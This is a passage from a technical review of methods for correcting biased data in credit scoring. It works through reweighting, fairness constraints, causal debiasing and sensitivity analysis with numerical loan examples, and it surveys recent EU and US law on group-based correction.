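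If the program's only input is each applicant's group and its cut-off is one half, the three sets of weights produce three different rules. The table gives the share of all applicants that each rule classifies correctly, judged by true repayment.

| | Prejudiced labels or late fees | Missing applicants | Unequal world |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights (approves only Group A) | 52% | 49% | 64% |
| Weight of 3.5 (approves everyone) | 60% | 60% | 48% |
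| Reweighing (rejects everyone) | 40% | 40% | 52% |

The weight of 3.5 is the best choice in the first two columns and the worst in the last, where the lender would expect 240 people in Group B to repay but only 120 would.

Reweighing looks worse here than it usually would because 48% happens to fall just below the cut-off. Suppose the lender also has the two-band score, and 75% of people in the high band and 25% of people in the low band repay. If the officers were prejudiced, 280 of the 400 people in Group B are in the high band.

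| Group B, prejudiced labels | Would repay | Good and bad marks | With a weight of 3.5 | With Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High band | 210 of 280 | 105 to 175 | 368 to 175 | 168 to 130 |
| Low band | 30 of 120 | 15 to 105 | 53 to 105 | 24 to 78 |

Without weights, bad marks outnumber good ones in both bands, and the program rejects all of Group B. With either set of weights, it approves the high band and rejects the low one, which is the best it can do with this score. Any weight between 1.67 and 7 on the good marks has the same effect, so a lender with a useful feature can make the right decisions even with a rather inaccurate weight.

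In the unequal world, only 40 people in Group B are in the high band. The low band has 90 good marks and 270 bad ones. Giving the good marks a weight of 3.5 changes the totals to 315 and 270, so the program approves the whole low band, and three quarters of those people default. Reweighing changes the totals to 144 and 201, so the program still rejects them. Reweighing's smaller correction is safer in this example, but partly because nobody's chance of repaying is close to one half. With a finer score, Reweighing would approve people in Group B whose recorded chance is as low as 32% and reject people in Group A whose chance is as high as 62%.

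### What Blum and Stangl proved

The prejudiced-label example with two bands is a case of a more general model by Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*. They suppose that each group has a best possible rule, which approves the same share of both groups (70% in the example) and is wrong about the same share of people, at random (25%). The two groups therefore have equal base rates. Group A's records are accurate, but three things can happen to Group B's:

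1. Each good risk stays in the file with probability g.
2. Each bad risk stays in the file with probability b.
3. Each good risk still in the file gets a bad mark with probability v.

A method succeeds if training on the biased file, with unlimited data, produces the original best rules.

For reweighting, they calculate a weight that gives Group B the same share of good risks as Group A. If good risks are missing and all labels are correct, the weight is 1 ÷ g. If labels are wrong and nobody is missing, it is

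[1 − a(1 − v)] ÷ [(1 − v)(1 − a)]

where a is Group A's share of good risks. For the loan table, g is 120 ÷ 420 and the first formula gives 3.5. With a = 0.6 and v = 0.5, the second gives 0.7 ÷ 0.2, which is also 3.5. The lender doesn't have to know g or v in advance, because it can work them out by comparing the groups, provided that the base rates really are equal.

The other methods look for the rule with the fewest recorded errors among those that satisfy a fairness measure on the biased file.

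| Does the method recover the best rules? | Good risks missing | Labels wrong | Both, possibly with bad risks missing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal opportunity | Yes, with conditions | Yes, with conditions | Yes, with conditions |
| Equalized odds | Yes, with conditions | No | No |

Blum and Stangl use a counterexample to show why reweighting can fail even when the features identify good risks perfectly. Suppose Group B has 240 people, 60 of whom are good risks. Officers mark half of those 60 as bad, and two thirds of the 180 real bad risks drop out of the file.

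| Group B | True numbers | Good marks in the file | Bad marks in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good risks | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Bad risks | 180 | 0 | 60 |
| All | 240 | 30 | 90 |

The recorded share of good risks is 30 of 120, or 25%, the same as Group A's. The two distortions cancel out in the total, so the formula gives a weight of 1 and reweighting changes nothing. But people with the features of a good risk now have 30 good marks and 30 bad marks, so the data give no basis for approving them rather than rejecting them. If officers mark down 36 of the 60 instead of 30, the weight rises to 1.33. This turns the 24 remaining good marks into 32, still fewer than the 36 bad marks, so the program rejects all of Group B.

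Training under equal opportunity avoids this mistake. A rule that rejects everyone in Group B would also have to reject every good risk in Group A, which would add many recorded errors. The best rule still satisfies the constraint because the officers mismarked good risks at random, so it approves the same share of good risks whether or not they kept their good marks.

Equalized odds fails when labels are wrong because the errors distort the false positive rates. A perfect rule approves the people whom officers wrongly marked as bad, and each of them counts as a false positive in the file. Group A has no such cases, so the perfect rule's measured false positive rates differ between the groups, which violates equalized odds.

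Equal opportunity works only if Group A has enough influence on the result. With r for Group B's share of the population and e for the best rule's error rate, the conditions are:

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)g(1 − 2v) − eb] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)b − eg(1 − 2v)] > 0

The first condition means that the best rules make fewer recorded errors than rejecting everybody would, and the second means that they make fewer than approving everybody would. In the two-band example with prejudiced labels, r is 0.4 and e is 0.25, so the left-hand sides are 0.2 and 0.6. If Group B is no more than a third of the population and e is below 0.25, both conditions hold however strong the bias is.

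### Where the proof stops applying

The assumption most likely to fail is that groups have equal base rates. Blum and Stangl accept that this may be unrealistic in some settings, but point to crimes that groups commit at similar rates despite large differences in arrest rates.

If the assumption is wrong, equal opportunity makes predictions worse, much as the weight of 3.5 does. In the unequal world, a lender that approves the high band accepts 87.5% of Group A's good risks and 25% of Group B's. To equalise these shares, the lender could approve 300 people from Group B's low band or reject 300 from Group A's high band, but either change adds 150 mistakes.

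The proof also requires the errors to fall at random on Group B's good risks. In the late-fee history, the errors fell only on people whose wages arrive after the payment is due. A rule that rejects those people still approves 100% of Group B's recorded good risks, so it can satisfy equal opportunity while rejecting 120 people who would repay.

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, explain more generally which distortions a method can reverse. If t is a person's true chance of being a good risk and c is b ÷ g, then in Blum and Stangl's model the recorded chance for someone in Group B is

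(1 − v)t ÷ [(1 − c)t + c]

This always rises with t, so the bias lowers or raises people's chances without changing their order within the group. The lender can correct its decisions by moving Group B's cut-off or by using a weight with the same effect. In the counterexample, c is one third and v is one half, so a true chance of 50% appears as 37.5%. Weighting the good marks by 1.67 turns the 30 into 50 and moves that chance back to 50%. Reweighting failed in the counterexample only because the lender chose the weight by comparing base rates. A lender that knew all three probabilities could have chosen a weight that worked.

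Counting late fees, by contrast, ranks people who are paid late below others who are no more likely to repay, so no single weight or cut-off for Group B can undo the bias.

Sharma and Deshpande also relax several of the original conditions. The best rule can be wrong more often about some kinds of people than others, as long as its error rate stays below a limit under one half and the base rates remain equal. They prove that the two inequalities are necessary and sufficient when the error rate is the same for everyone. They extend the result to any population if the lender may leave a small share of cases undecided, with a penalty, and to any kind of model if the best model of that kind is fair and sufficiently robust.

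They are also more favourable to demographic parity, which Blum and Stangl dismissed as inadequate. Blum and Stangl's objection is sound when people are missing from the data. If half of Group B are good risks and half of those drop out, a perfect rule approves only a third of the Group B members left in the file, compared with half of Group A, so demographic parity rules it out. But wrong labels alone don't change who is in the file, so the best rules still approve equal shares of both groups, and Sharma and Deshpande's conditions reduce to 2rv(1 − e) < 1 − 2e. In the two-band example, this inequality becomes 0.3 < 0.5, so demographic parity would recover the best rules.

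All of these proofs assume unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, simulated Blum and Stangl's setting with limited data and found that recovering from missing good risks took considerable data, even with fairly simple models. With smaller data sets and mild or moderate bias, training under equalized odds did no better than ordinary training. It also did poorly on other kinds of bias, including wrong labels, where the theory predicts this result. They did not run the same test on equal opportunity, which has stronger theoretical support.

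### Tests that add a known bias

Experimenters can check a correction against the truth if they start with clean data, add a bias to the training records and leave the test records alone. The lending simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* used 100,000 invented applicants, two thirds of them for training. Before any bias was added, a random forest was 86% accurate and approved 43% of both men and women. The experimenters then lowered women's recorded repayment, as if bank clerks had been stricter with them about deadlines, and scored the models on true repayment.

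Deleting the group column and requiring demographic parity each removed the unfairness, but requiring equal opportunity did not, which seems to contradict Blum and Stangl's proof. The likely reason is that this simulation subtracts the same amount from every woman's underlying repayment score, so most of the wrong labels go to women who only just qualified. This makes the cut-off for women too high, as missing outcomes did in Kallus and Zhou's work.

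In a second version, clerks were stricter with women on low salaries and more lenient with women on high ones. Demographic parity now equalised approval rates but barely reduced the gaps in error rates. Only deleting the sex column still worked. None of the other features was related to sex, which is rare in real data sets, so a model without that column could not treat men and women differently.

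Deleting the group column had the opposite effect when the bias was in a feature. In simulated college admissions, the experimenters understated Group B's test scores and left the labels correct. A model given each applicant's group learned to correct for the understatement, losing a little accuracy but treating the groups equally. Without the group column, the model could not make that correction and became both less accurate and unfair by every measure. When Group B's skills were actually lower because of past disadvantage, deleting the column changed nothing, since the test scores already reflected the difference.

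The same simulations support the distinction between having too few members of a group in the data and having too few of its good risks. Removing Group B's members at random had no effect on fairness or accuracy until almost none were left, but keeping mainly those with low values of a relevant feature produced large gaps. The researchers did not test reweighting on any of these biases.

Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, tested a form of causal debiasing in which the developer writes down how the bias arose. In their loan example, a short program states that 10% of people from poor neighbourhoods who could repay are refused anyway. Training then works as follows:

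1. A neural network predicts each applicant's true label.
2. The program converts that prediction into the probability of the recorded label.
3. Training adjusts the network so that the converted predictions match the records.
4. The developer removes the program and uses the network's predictions of the true label.

The training data were artificial sets of 10,000 records with wrong labels, mismeasured features or features worsened by past discrimination, and the test data were unbiased. When the program contained the correct bias rate, the network came close to one trained on clean data, in both accuracy and the gap between groups. The alternatives included deleting the group column, changing labels with an earlier method of Kamiran and Calders, and adjusting cut-offs for demographic parity. These generally closed the gap but were less accurate. When the groups also had a real difference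 in outcomes, the alternatives removed that difference too, while the network kept it.

This test favours the new method, because only Adriaensen and colleagues' network received the true bias rate. They therefore also tried wrong rates. When the true rate was 30%, the network did best with an assumed rate of 30%, and small errors in the assumed rate made little difference. They calculate that 184 members of the disadvantaged group who are known to be good risks would be enough to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

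Adriaensen and colleagues also used the student records from Defrance and colleagues' test, which contain both guesses and actual results. The experimenters who collected the guesses had primed the guessers against boys. Scored on the actual results, the new method predicted better than the other corrections, but it was further from the network trained on clean labels than it had been in the simulations. Programs with simpler assumptions, such as that nobody received an undeserved pass, predicted better than the full program. Adriaensen and colleagues suggest that the data contain too few students who failed (67 girls and 82 boys) to estimate every rate well.

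In a test on judging whether celebrities' mouths were slightly open in photographs, training on cleaned labels improved the prediction score by about 10%. The method achieved part of that gain with the original labels. It did much better when it allowed for errors related to three attributes (smiling, blur and high cheekbones) than when it allowed for only one.

Neither set of experiments includes reweighting. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) tested it in 16 simulated loan scenarios. They varied Group A's share of applicants from 50% to 80%, and in 12 of the scenarios they raised Group A's qualification scores by 40–60% and cut Group B's by the same percentage. The table counts how often each method came first or second among five options when the models trained on all the data at once.

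| | Best or second-best predictions | Fairest or second-fairest |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Reweighing | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Fixed weights (0.5 for Group A, 1.5 for Group B) | 6 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Demographic parity during training | 1 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Equalized odds during training | 15 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

The fixed weights could do little to correct prejudice because they multiply a group's good and bad marks by the same number, which leaves the group's odds of a good mark unchanged.

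The rankings are a poor guide to which method comes closest to the truth. Inácio and colleagues scored the methods on labels from the same distorted process as the training labels, and they describe no test on unbiased labels. Reweighing's poor prediction scores are therefore weak evidence against it, and equalized odds may have done well partly because it treats the biased labels as correct.

### Causal training without a fairness goal

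Some researchers hope that a model that learns about causes will be less likely to pick up bias. TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, is one way to test this. Its developers trained it on millions of synthetic data sets generated by structural causal models, and it makes predictions from a user's records without further training. It isn't a debiasing method because, unlike FairPFN, it predicts the recorded labels.

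Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, ran two tests on four standard data sets. In the first, they added a made-up feature that correlated positively with the label in the training data and negatively in the test data, so a model that relied on it would make many mistakes. In the second, they trained on 500 records after removing 70% of a group chosen partly by outcome, such as ethnic minority students with high entrance-exam scores. The table compares TabPFN with a random forest. The last two columns show the difference in error rates between groups, averaged over two protected attributes. A difference of zero would satisfy equalized odds.

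| | Accuracy after the reversal: TabPFN | Accuracy after the reversal: random forest | Gap after selection: TabPFN | Gap after selection: random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 87% | 68% | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Bank customers | 97% | 94% | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Law students | 21% | 56% | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 75% | 77% | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Liu and colleagues' conclusion that TabPFN resists misleading correlations clearly holds for the heart data, where logistic regression fell to 49%. But TabPFN had no advantage on Adult, and it collapsed on the law-school data, as did most of the models. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to very uneven numbers of people across groups and outcomes.

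The selection test shows no consistent gain in fairness. TabPFN had a smaller gap than the random forest on two data sets, a larger one on the third and almost the same one on the fourth. It also had larger gaps in approval rates than the random forest on the law-school and Adult data. These figures are probably noisy, since on the bank and law-school data every model had a smaller gap after the biased selection than after random sampling. Still, the result is what one would expect, because knowing many possible causal mechanisms can help a model ignore an irrelevant feature but doesn't provide the outcomes the missing people would have had. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

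### Bias sources and corrections compared

The table lists each source of bias with the corrections that can reasonably be argued for. "Proof" means a result that holds if its assumptions do, not evidence that real data satisfy those assumptions.

| Source of bias | Method | Condition for success | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced labels, with errors at random among a group's good risks | Weights that equalise base rates | True base rates are equal and nobody is selectively missing | Proof by Blum and Stangl |
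| The same | Training under equal opportunity | True base rates are equal and the disadvantaged group is not too large | Proof by Blum and Stangl, extended by Sharma and Deshpande |
| The same | Causal model of the labelling | The developer knows roughly how often labels are wrong | Simulations and student records, both scored on better labels, by Adriaensen and colleagues |
| Prejudiced labels, with errors mostly among borderline people | Demographic parity | The bias lowers everyone in the group by about the same amount | Simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* |
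| The same | Deleting the group column | No other feature reveals group | The same simulations |
| Real inequality caused by past discrimination | Causal repair or separate cut-offs | People agree on which effects are unfair and accept more forecasting errors | Leininger and colleagues' repair closed the gaps, but on test data they had also altered |
| People missing for recorded reasons | Inverse-probability weights | Everyone had some chance of inclusion | UK Biobank, where weights removed 69% of the bias in the harder test |
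| Good risks missing at random within a group | Weights or equal opportunity | True base rates are equal and there are plenty of data | Proof by Blum and Stangl; weaker results for equalized odds with limited data by Akpinar and colleagues |
| Wrong labels and missing people together | Equal opportunity, or weights based on known rates of both | As for each bias alone | Proof for equal opportunity; the counterexample rules out weights based only on base rates |
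| A label that is a poor proxy | A better label | Someone recorded, or can still collect, a closer measure | Obermeyer and colleagues' health label, which cut the excess illness by 84% |
| A feature measured differently across groups | Keeping the group column, or a causal model of the error | The labels are correct | Simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* and by Adriaensen and colleagues |

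## Whether the information the methods need can be obtained

Most of the conditions for success in that comparison concern facts that aren't in the loan file. The lender may not know which group its applicants belong to, how the file came to be wrong, or which facts about people influence which others. The table lists what each method needs.

| Method | Group membership | Kind and rate of bias | Causal graph |
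|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | During training | Not to calculate the weights, but to know whether they help | No |
| Weights that reverse a known bias | During training, if the bias depends on group | Both | No |
| Equal opportunity during training | During training | Kind only | No |
| Separate cut-offs | To set the cut-offs and again for every decision | Enough to know whether the labels are sound | No |
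| Causal debiasing | During training, and for some methods at every decision | As part of the causal model | Yes, or assumptions that replace it |

To check whether any of these methods worked, the lender also needs accurate outcomes for at least some people.

### Group membership under European law

European data protection law allows companies to use "special categories" of personal data only in limited circumstances. The notes to the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* list these categories, which include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so a lender that wants to compare men with women faces fewer legal obstacles than one that wants to compare ethnic groups.

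The AI Act of 2024 requires companies that develop high-risk systems, including most credit scoring, to examine their data for bias and correct it. It also let them use special categories of data for this purpose, an exception that van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, analyses. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a. A company may now use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if it meets six conditions:

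1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The company limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, such as replacing names with codes.
3. It controls and documents who has access.
4. It does not pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
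6. It records why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The new exception also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the developers and users of other AI systems whose biases could cause serious harm or unlawful discrimination. The European Union gives the example of a scoring tool for public permits that keeps some groups from getting services. These organisations may look for bias under Article 4a but do not have to. According to the National Law Review, European data protection authorities recommended clear limits on the scope of the change while it was still a proposal.

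These conditions suit some corrections better than others. A lender could use ethnic origin to calculate weights, train its model and then delete the data. Separate cut-offs and most counterfactually fair predictors need the group of every new applicant, and an exception that requires deletion probably doesn't allow a lender to keep asking for it. Deletion also makes it harder to check later whether the correction still works. Even a lender with a legal right to use the data may not have it for everyone, since applicants may decline to state their ethnic origin, and those who decline may differ from those who answer.

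### The US dispute over group-based correction

In the United States, the argument is mainly about what companies may do with group data once they have it. A lender may cause disparate impact even if it ignores race, but using race to narrow a gap between groups risks a claim of disparate treatment.

An executive order of April 2025 directs all federal agencies to give enforcement of disparate-impact liability a low priority. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) associates this liability with "race-oriented policies and practices to rebalance outcomes along racial lines". The order can't repeal statutes that provide for disparate-impact liability, but it directs the Attorney General to repeal or amend regulations on racial discrimination that do.

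In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, a final rule that changes the provisions on disparate impact and on special purpose credit programs, which lenders can design for people with special social needs. According to the National Consumer Law Center's critical summary, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the main US law against credit discrimination does not cover disparate impact at all under the new rule, which also practically ends special purpose credit programs at for-profit lenders. The rule took effect in July 2026, and a lawsuit seeks to overturn it.

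Colorado's 2024 AI law had gone in the other direction. It required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unintended disparate impact, but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case, arguing that both the requirement and the exemption violate the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. HR Dive (2026) reports that a judge soon paused enforcement at the parties' joint request.

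In May, Colorado replaced the law before it took effect. The new version applies from January 2027 and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). This may make some or all of the lawsuit's claims moot, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, so the court may never rule on the argument.

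Separate cut-offs are probably the correction most open to legal challenge, because the lender openly applies a different standard to each group. Reweighing the data and then leaving out the group column produces a rule that treats people with the same features alike, but the lender still used group to calculate the weights. None of these events settles whether courts would consider the difference between the two methods important.

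A Justice Department official also complained that laws like Colorado's force AI models to "produce false results". That is a reasonable description of what a weight of 3.5 does to the loan table if the table reflects real inequality, but if the officers were prejudiced, the uncorrected model produces more false results. A lender might defend its correction by saying it makes predictions more accurate, but the file alone can't prove that.

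### The kind and rate of bias

To find out which history is true, the lender could test its officers with pairs of invented applications, as Kline and colleagues tested employers. This would show how often current officers mark people down, but those who made the old decisions may have behaved differently.

The lender could also find out what happened to some of the people it marked as bad risks. Adriaensen and colleagues' figure of 184 known good risks suggests that it would not need to trace very many. Blum and Stangl's formula avoids this work only if the true base rates are equal, which is often the point in dispute. If the lender has no such evidence, it can calculate how the results change as the assumed rate of bias rises.

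### Why different graphs fit the same data

A causal graph also requires evidence from outside the lender's records, because a correlation between two facts in those records often doesn't establish which one affects the other.

| Applicants with degrees | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| North | 324 of 540 (60%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| South | 24 of 60 (40%) | 96 of 320 (30%) |
| All | 348 of 600 (58%) | 136 of 400 (34%) |

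Perhaps northern schools are better, so where people grow up affects whether they get a degree. In that case, 48% of Group B would have degrees if its members were spread across the city as Group A's are, so 14 of the 24 points in the gap come from where people live. Or perhaps graduates move north because they can afford to, and none of the gap comes from where people live. Both graphs can reproduce every number in the table. But a lender that accepts differences in education and objects to the effects of segregated housing would remove 14 points under the first graph and none under the second. Data on more applicants would not help the lender choose between the graphs, but records of where people lived as children might.

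Data can rule out some causal graphs. If education affects income and income affects savings, with no other links, then education and savings are unrelated among people with the same income. The same pattern appears if both arrows point the other way, or if income affects both education and savings. It does not usually appear if education and savings both affect income, so a program can tell that graph from the other three. Causal discovery algorithms search for patterns like these to narrow down the possible graphs, of which there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten variables.

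### Fairness results as ranges

Instead of choosing one graph, a developer can check whether the plausible graphs agree. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, do this as follows:

1. State what is already known, such as that no other recorded fact can cause a person's race.
2. Draw many random samples from the training data and run a discovery algorithm on each.
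3. List all the graphs that fit the patterns the algorithm finds.
4. Fit equations to each graph and calculate what each person's features would have been in the other group.
5. Count how many of the model's predictions change, and report the average and the range that covers 95% of the graphs.

They tried this on COMPAS with three models that predict reoffending without using race as a feature. They assumed that race, age and sex come before the other variables and do not affect one another. The figures in brackets are the ranges.

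| Model | White defendants whose prediction changes from "no" to "yes" if Black | Black defendants whose prediction changes from "yes" to "no" if white |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% (41.7–42.3%) | 37.2% (36.7–37.3%) |
| Gradient boosting (another method that combines decision trees) | 28.8% (28.8–28.8%) | 28.2% (28.2–28.2%) |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% (24.5–29.1%) | 39.1% (37.4–41.7%) |

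The choice of model matters much more here than the choice of graph, and every combination points to a large effect of race. On Adult, the result depended more on prior knowledge. Without restrictions on the graphs, the audit suggested no discrimination, but with high uncertainty. After the researchers ruled out implausible arrows, such as one from occupation to sex, it indicated unfairness to women with high confidence. Yet the links found by the discovery algorithm had become less consistent, so graphs can differ a good deal and still lead to similar conclusions about the predictions.

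However, a narrow range doesn't show that the restrictions are right. In a test on 1,000 artificial records, of the people a logistic regression rejected, the share who would have been accepted had they been in the other group ranged from 0% to 60% with no restrictions. The range was 50–67% when the researchers specified that group comes first, but 0–7% when they forbade a link from group to one of the two features. Someone who saw only one of the last two ranges could confidently conclude that the share was large or that it was small, depending on which range they saw.

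The method also assumes that the data have no hidden common causes or selection bias. That is hard to accept for COMPAS, which includes only people who came before the courts. Fawkes and colleagues add that membership in a data set nearly always depends partly on the protected attribute, so ordinary causal graphs can't correctly represent most data sets that fairness researchers use.

### Graphs from algorithms and from experts

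An expert can supply links that an algorithm misses. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) worked with a medical expert to draw a graph with 27 links, then compared it with the graphs that four algorithms produced from the records of 299 heart-failure patients. The comparison ignored the direction of the links.

| Algorithm | Expert's links found | Links not in the expert's graph |
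|---|---|---|
| PC | 7 of 27 | 4 |
| FCI | 7 of 27 | 4 |
| GES | 6 of 27 | 1 |
| ICA-LiNGAM | 10 of 27 | 3 |

The researchers then estimated how gender affects the chance of death. The direct effect was −6.88% with the expert's graph and +3.17% with the FCI graph, and the indirect effect changed from −4.48% to +5.03%. However, neither direct effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. With the expert's graph, the direct and indirect effects both had standard deviations above 39%.

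The graphs differ more clearly in which variables they treat as mediators. Only one, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, is a mediator in both. The other mediators in the expert's graph are confounders in the FCI graph, so differences that the expert's graph attributes to gender no longer count as effects of gender. A developer who wanted to remove the effects of gender would therefore change different things depending on the graph.

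The study is good evidence that an expert and the algorithms can disagree about the graph, but it does not show which is closer to the truth. The benchmark graph comes mainly from one expert, who drew it after the data were collected, and it contains loops, which the algorithms do not allow. With only 299 patients, an algorithm will also miss many weak links.

A developer who is unsure whether a causal link exists should probably include it in the graph. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) simulated 10,000 loan applicants and added direct discrimination by gender. They measured the share of decisions that change when gender changes only along forbidden causal paths. With the correct graph, the share was 43%. Adding a false link raised it only to 44.5%, but omitting the direct link from gender to the outcome lowered it to 1.2%,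 so the audit missed almost all of the discrimination.

A lender might prefer the graph that makes its model look fair. Kareem and Çeliktaş therefore propose that lenders commit to a graph before they start using a model, with a tamper-evident record of each decision. This would stop a lender from changing the graph later, but the lender could still choose a favorable one at the start. For their own graph, they asked two experts to work independently. The experts' agreement was 0.81 on which links exist and 0.74 on which are acceptable, where 1 is perfect agreement.

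### Whether race or sex can be a cause

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* that even a causal graph everyone agreed on would rest on a mistake. Causal models treat sex as a trait that exists by itself and then produces effects, such as a lower income or a choice of university department. In their view, many of these effects are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a particular society. If so, nobody can change a person's sex in the model while holding everything else fixed, because some of those other things are part of what sex is.

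If belonging to Group B partly consists of growing up in certain neighbourhoods and being treated in certain ways by employers, there is no clear answer to what a Group B applicant would have earned as a member of Group A. It isn't obvious which parts of the applicant's life would stay the same. The equations still produce a precise figure, which makes this problem easy to miss.

One reply is to study perceived group instead. An experimenter can't change an applicant's race but can change the name on an application, as Kline and colleagues did, and see how the employer responds. The effect of perceived race on the employer's response is well defined, and it is the effect that matters if the complaint is about a decision-maker's prejudice. But it is only part of what causal debiasing tries to correct. In the causal model of the loan table, such an experiment could measure the 12 points that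 come from how officers treat people, but not the 12 that come from income.

A researcher can ask about specific paths from group to repayment. For example, employers could pay Group B the same wages for the same work, or the lender could charge everyone the same interest rate. The effect of either change on repayment doesn't depend on imagining the applicant as someone else. Fawkes and colleagues mention a related option for their own work, in which group is a label for the causal model that applies to a person. The arrows from group then represent statistical differences rather than effects.

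These replies defend much of causal analysis, including most of what a lender would need to find prejudice in its own decisions. They give less support to counterfactual fairness and to repairs such as *fairadapt*, which require a complete account of how someone's life would have gone in the other group. They also don't answer the moral part of the objection, since someone still has to decide which differences between the groups a fair comparison should hold fixed.

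### Testing corrections without reliable outcomes

A developer could ignore these disputes if it had accurate outcomes to test a correction against, but standard benchmarks often don't provide them. Fawkes and colleagues audited 14 data sets for proxy labels, as well as for selection bias and extra-classificatory policies.

| Problem | Share of data sets |
|---|---|
| The label is a proxy for the outcome of interest | 69% |
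| Some people or outcomes are missing | 85% |
| The organisation's other policies may affect the outcome | 85% |
| At least one of these | 100% |
| At least two | 92% |
| All three | 61% |

(The percentages fit 13 data sets better than 14.) The audit records whether each problem is present but doesn't assess whether it is large enough to matter. Even so, a method may do well on these benchmarks only because its results match distorted records.

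Fawkes and colleagues then calculated how far a measured gap could be from the true one. Their method needs only each person's group, recorded label and prediction. For wrong labels, it works like this:

1. Draw a causal graph that includes both the true outcome and the recorded label.
2. Set a limit on the share of labels that may be wrong.
3. List every way in which each variable could respond to its causes. The list is finite because every variable has only a few possible values.
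4. Search all the mixtures of these responses that would reproduce the recorded data, and find the smallest and largest value of the fairness measure.
5. Raise the limit and repeat.

When people are missing from the data, the limit is their share of the population. For other policies, such as interest rates, it is the policy's average effect on the outcome. The search program can stop early and still give valid bounds, though they may be wider than necessary.

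The earlier rule with a lower cut-off for Group B illustrates such bounds. Of the group's 400 members, it approves 150, including 80 with good marks, and rejects 250, including 40 with good marks. Suppose every good mark is correct but some bad marks may be wrong.

| Bad marks that may be wrong | Share of Group B approved | Share of those who would repay that the rule approves | Share of those approved who would repay |
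|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67% | 53% |
| Up to 12 | 37.5% | 61–70% | 53–61% |
| Up to 40 | 37.5% | 50–75% | 53–80% |
| Up to 80 | 37.5% | 40–79% | 53–100% |

With no wrong marks, the rule satisfies equal opportunity exactly. With 40 wrong marks, a tenth of the group, the rule could be as much as 17 points worse for Group B or 8 points better. The approval rate doesn't change because it is calculated without the labels.

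Fawkes and colleagues found the same order when they trained three kinds of model on the benchmark data sets. Demographic parity was the least fragile. Gaps in true or false positive rates were more fragile, and equalized odds was more fragile still, because they scored it by the larger of those two gaps. Predictive parity, which compares how often predictions are right in each group, was the most fragile. If up to 5% of labels were wrong and 5% of people were missing, a model trained on Adult to satisfy equalized odds could have the largest possible true gap.

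That is a worst case, and real errors are unlikely to fall where they would do the most damage. The robustness of demographic parity also does not address Hardt and colleagues' objection that the criterion ignores who would repay.

### What a sensitivity analysis can establish

Calculations like these, called sensitivity analyses, can show how much bias it would take to overturn a conclusion. That is often easier to judge than how much bias the data contain, which these analyses can't reveal. Kareem and Çeliktaş added a hidden factor to their simulation and gradually strengthened it. Even at the greatest strength they tried, the lower bound on the share of decisions affected by discrimination was about 21%, far above their limit of 5%. An auditor could therefore reject the claim that a hidden factor of that kind explains the result. But a sensitivity analysis covers only the errors that someone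 thought to include, so varying a hidden factor does not correct for a forbidden path that the graph leaves out.

Sensitivity analysis can also show which assumption a result depends on. If the officers mismarked good risks at random, regardless of score, the rule approves 67% of the people in Group B who would repay, however many marks are wrong. Fawkes and colleagues proved a general version of this result and tested it on COMPAS. The corresponding assumption there is that some people reoffend without a record of it, but nobody has a false record. They warn that an unrealistic assumption can make bounds falsely reassuring, and recommend starting with very few assumptions and adding others one at a time. In the loan example, the lender would learn to check whether officers made more mistakes about people with low scores.

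The lender may not need a precise answer. If it knows only each applicant's group and uses a cut-off of one half, it should approve Group B if more than 200 of the 400 would repay. For that, more than 80 of the 280 bad marks, or about 29%, must be wrong. Suppose the lender makes loans to a random 100 of the 280. If the officers were prejudiced, about 43 would repay, which would put the true share of wrong marks between 33% and 53%, high enough to justify approving the group. If the world is unequal and every bad mark is correct, nobody would repay. The lender could then stop after 20 loans, because 20 defaults in a row would have less than a 1% chance if 29% of the marks were wrong.

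## Whether the methods work in neural networks and language models

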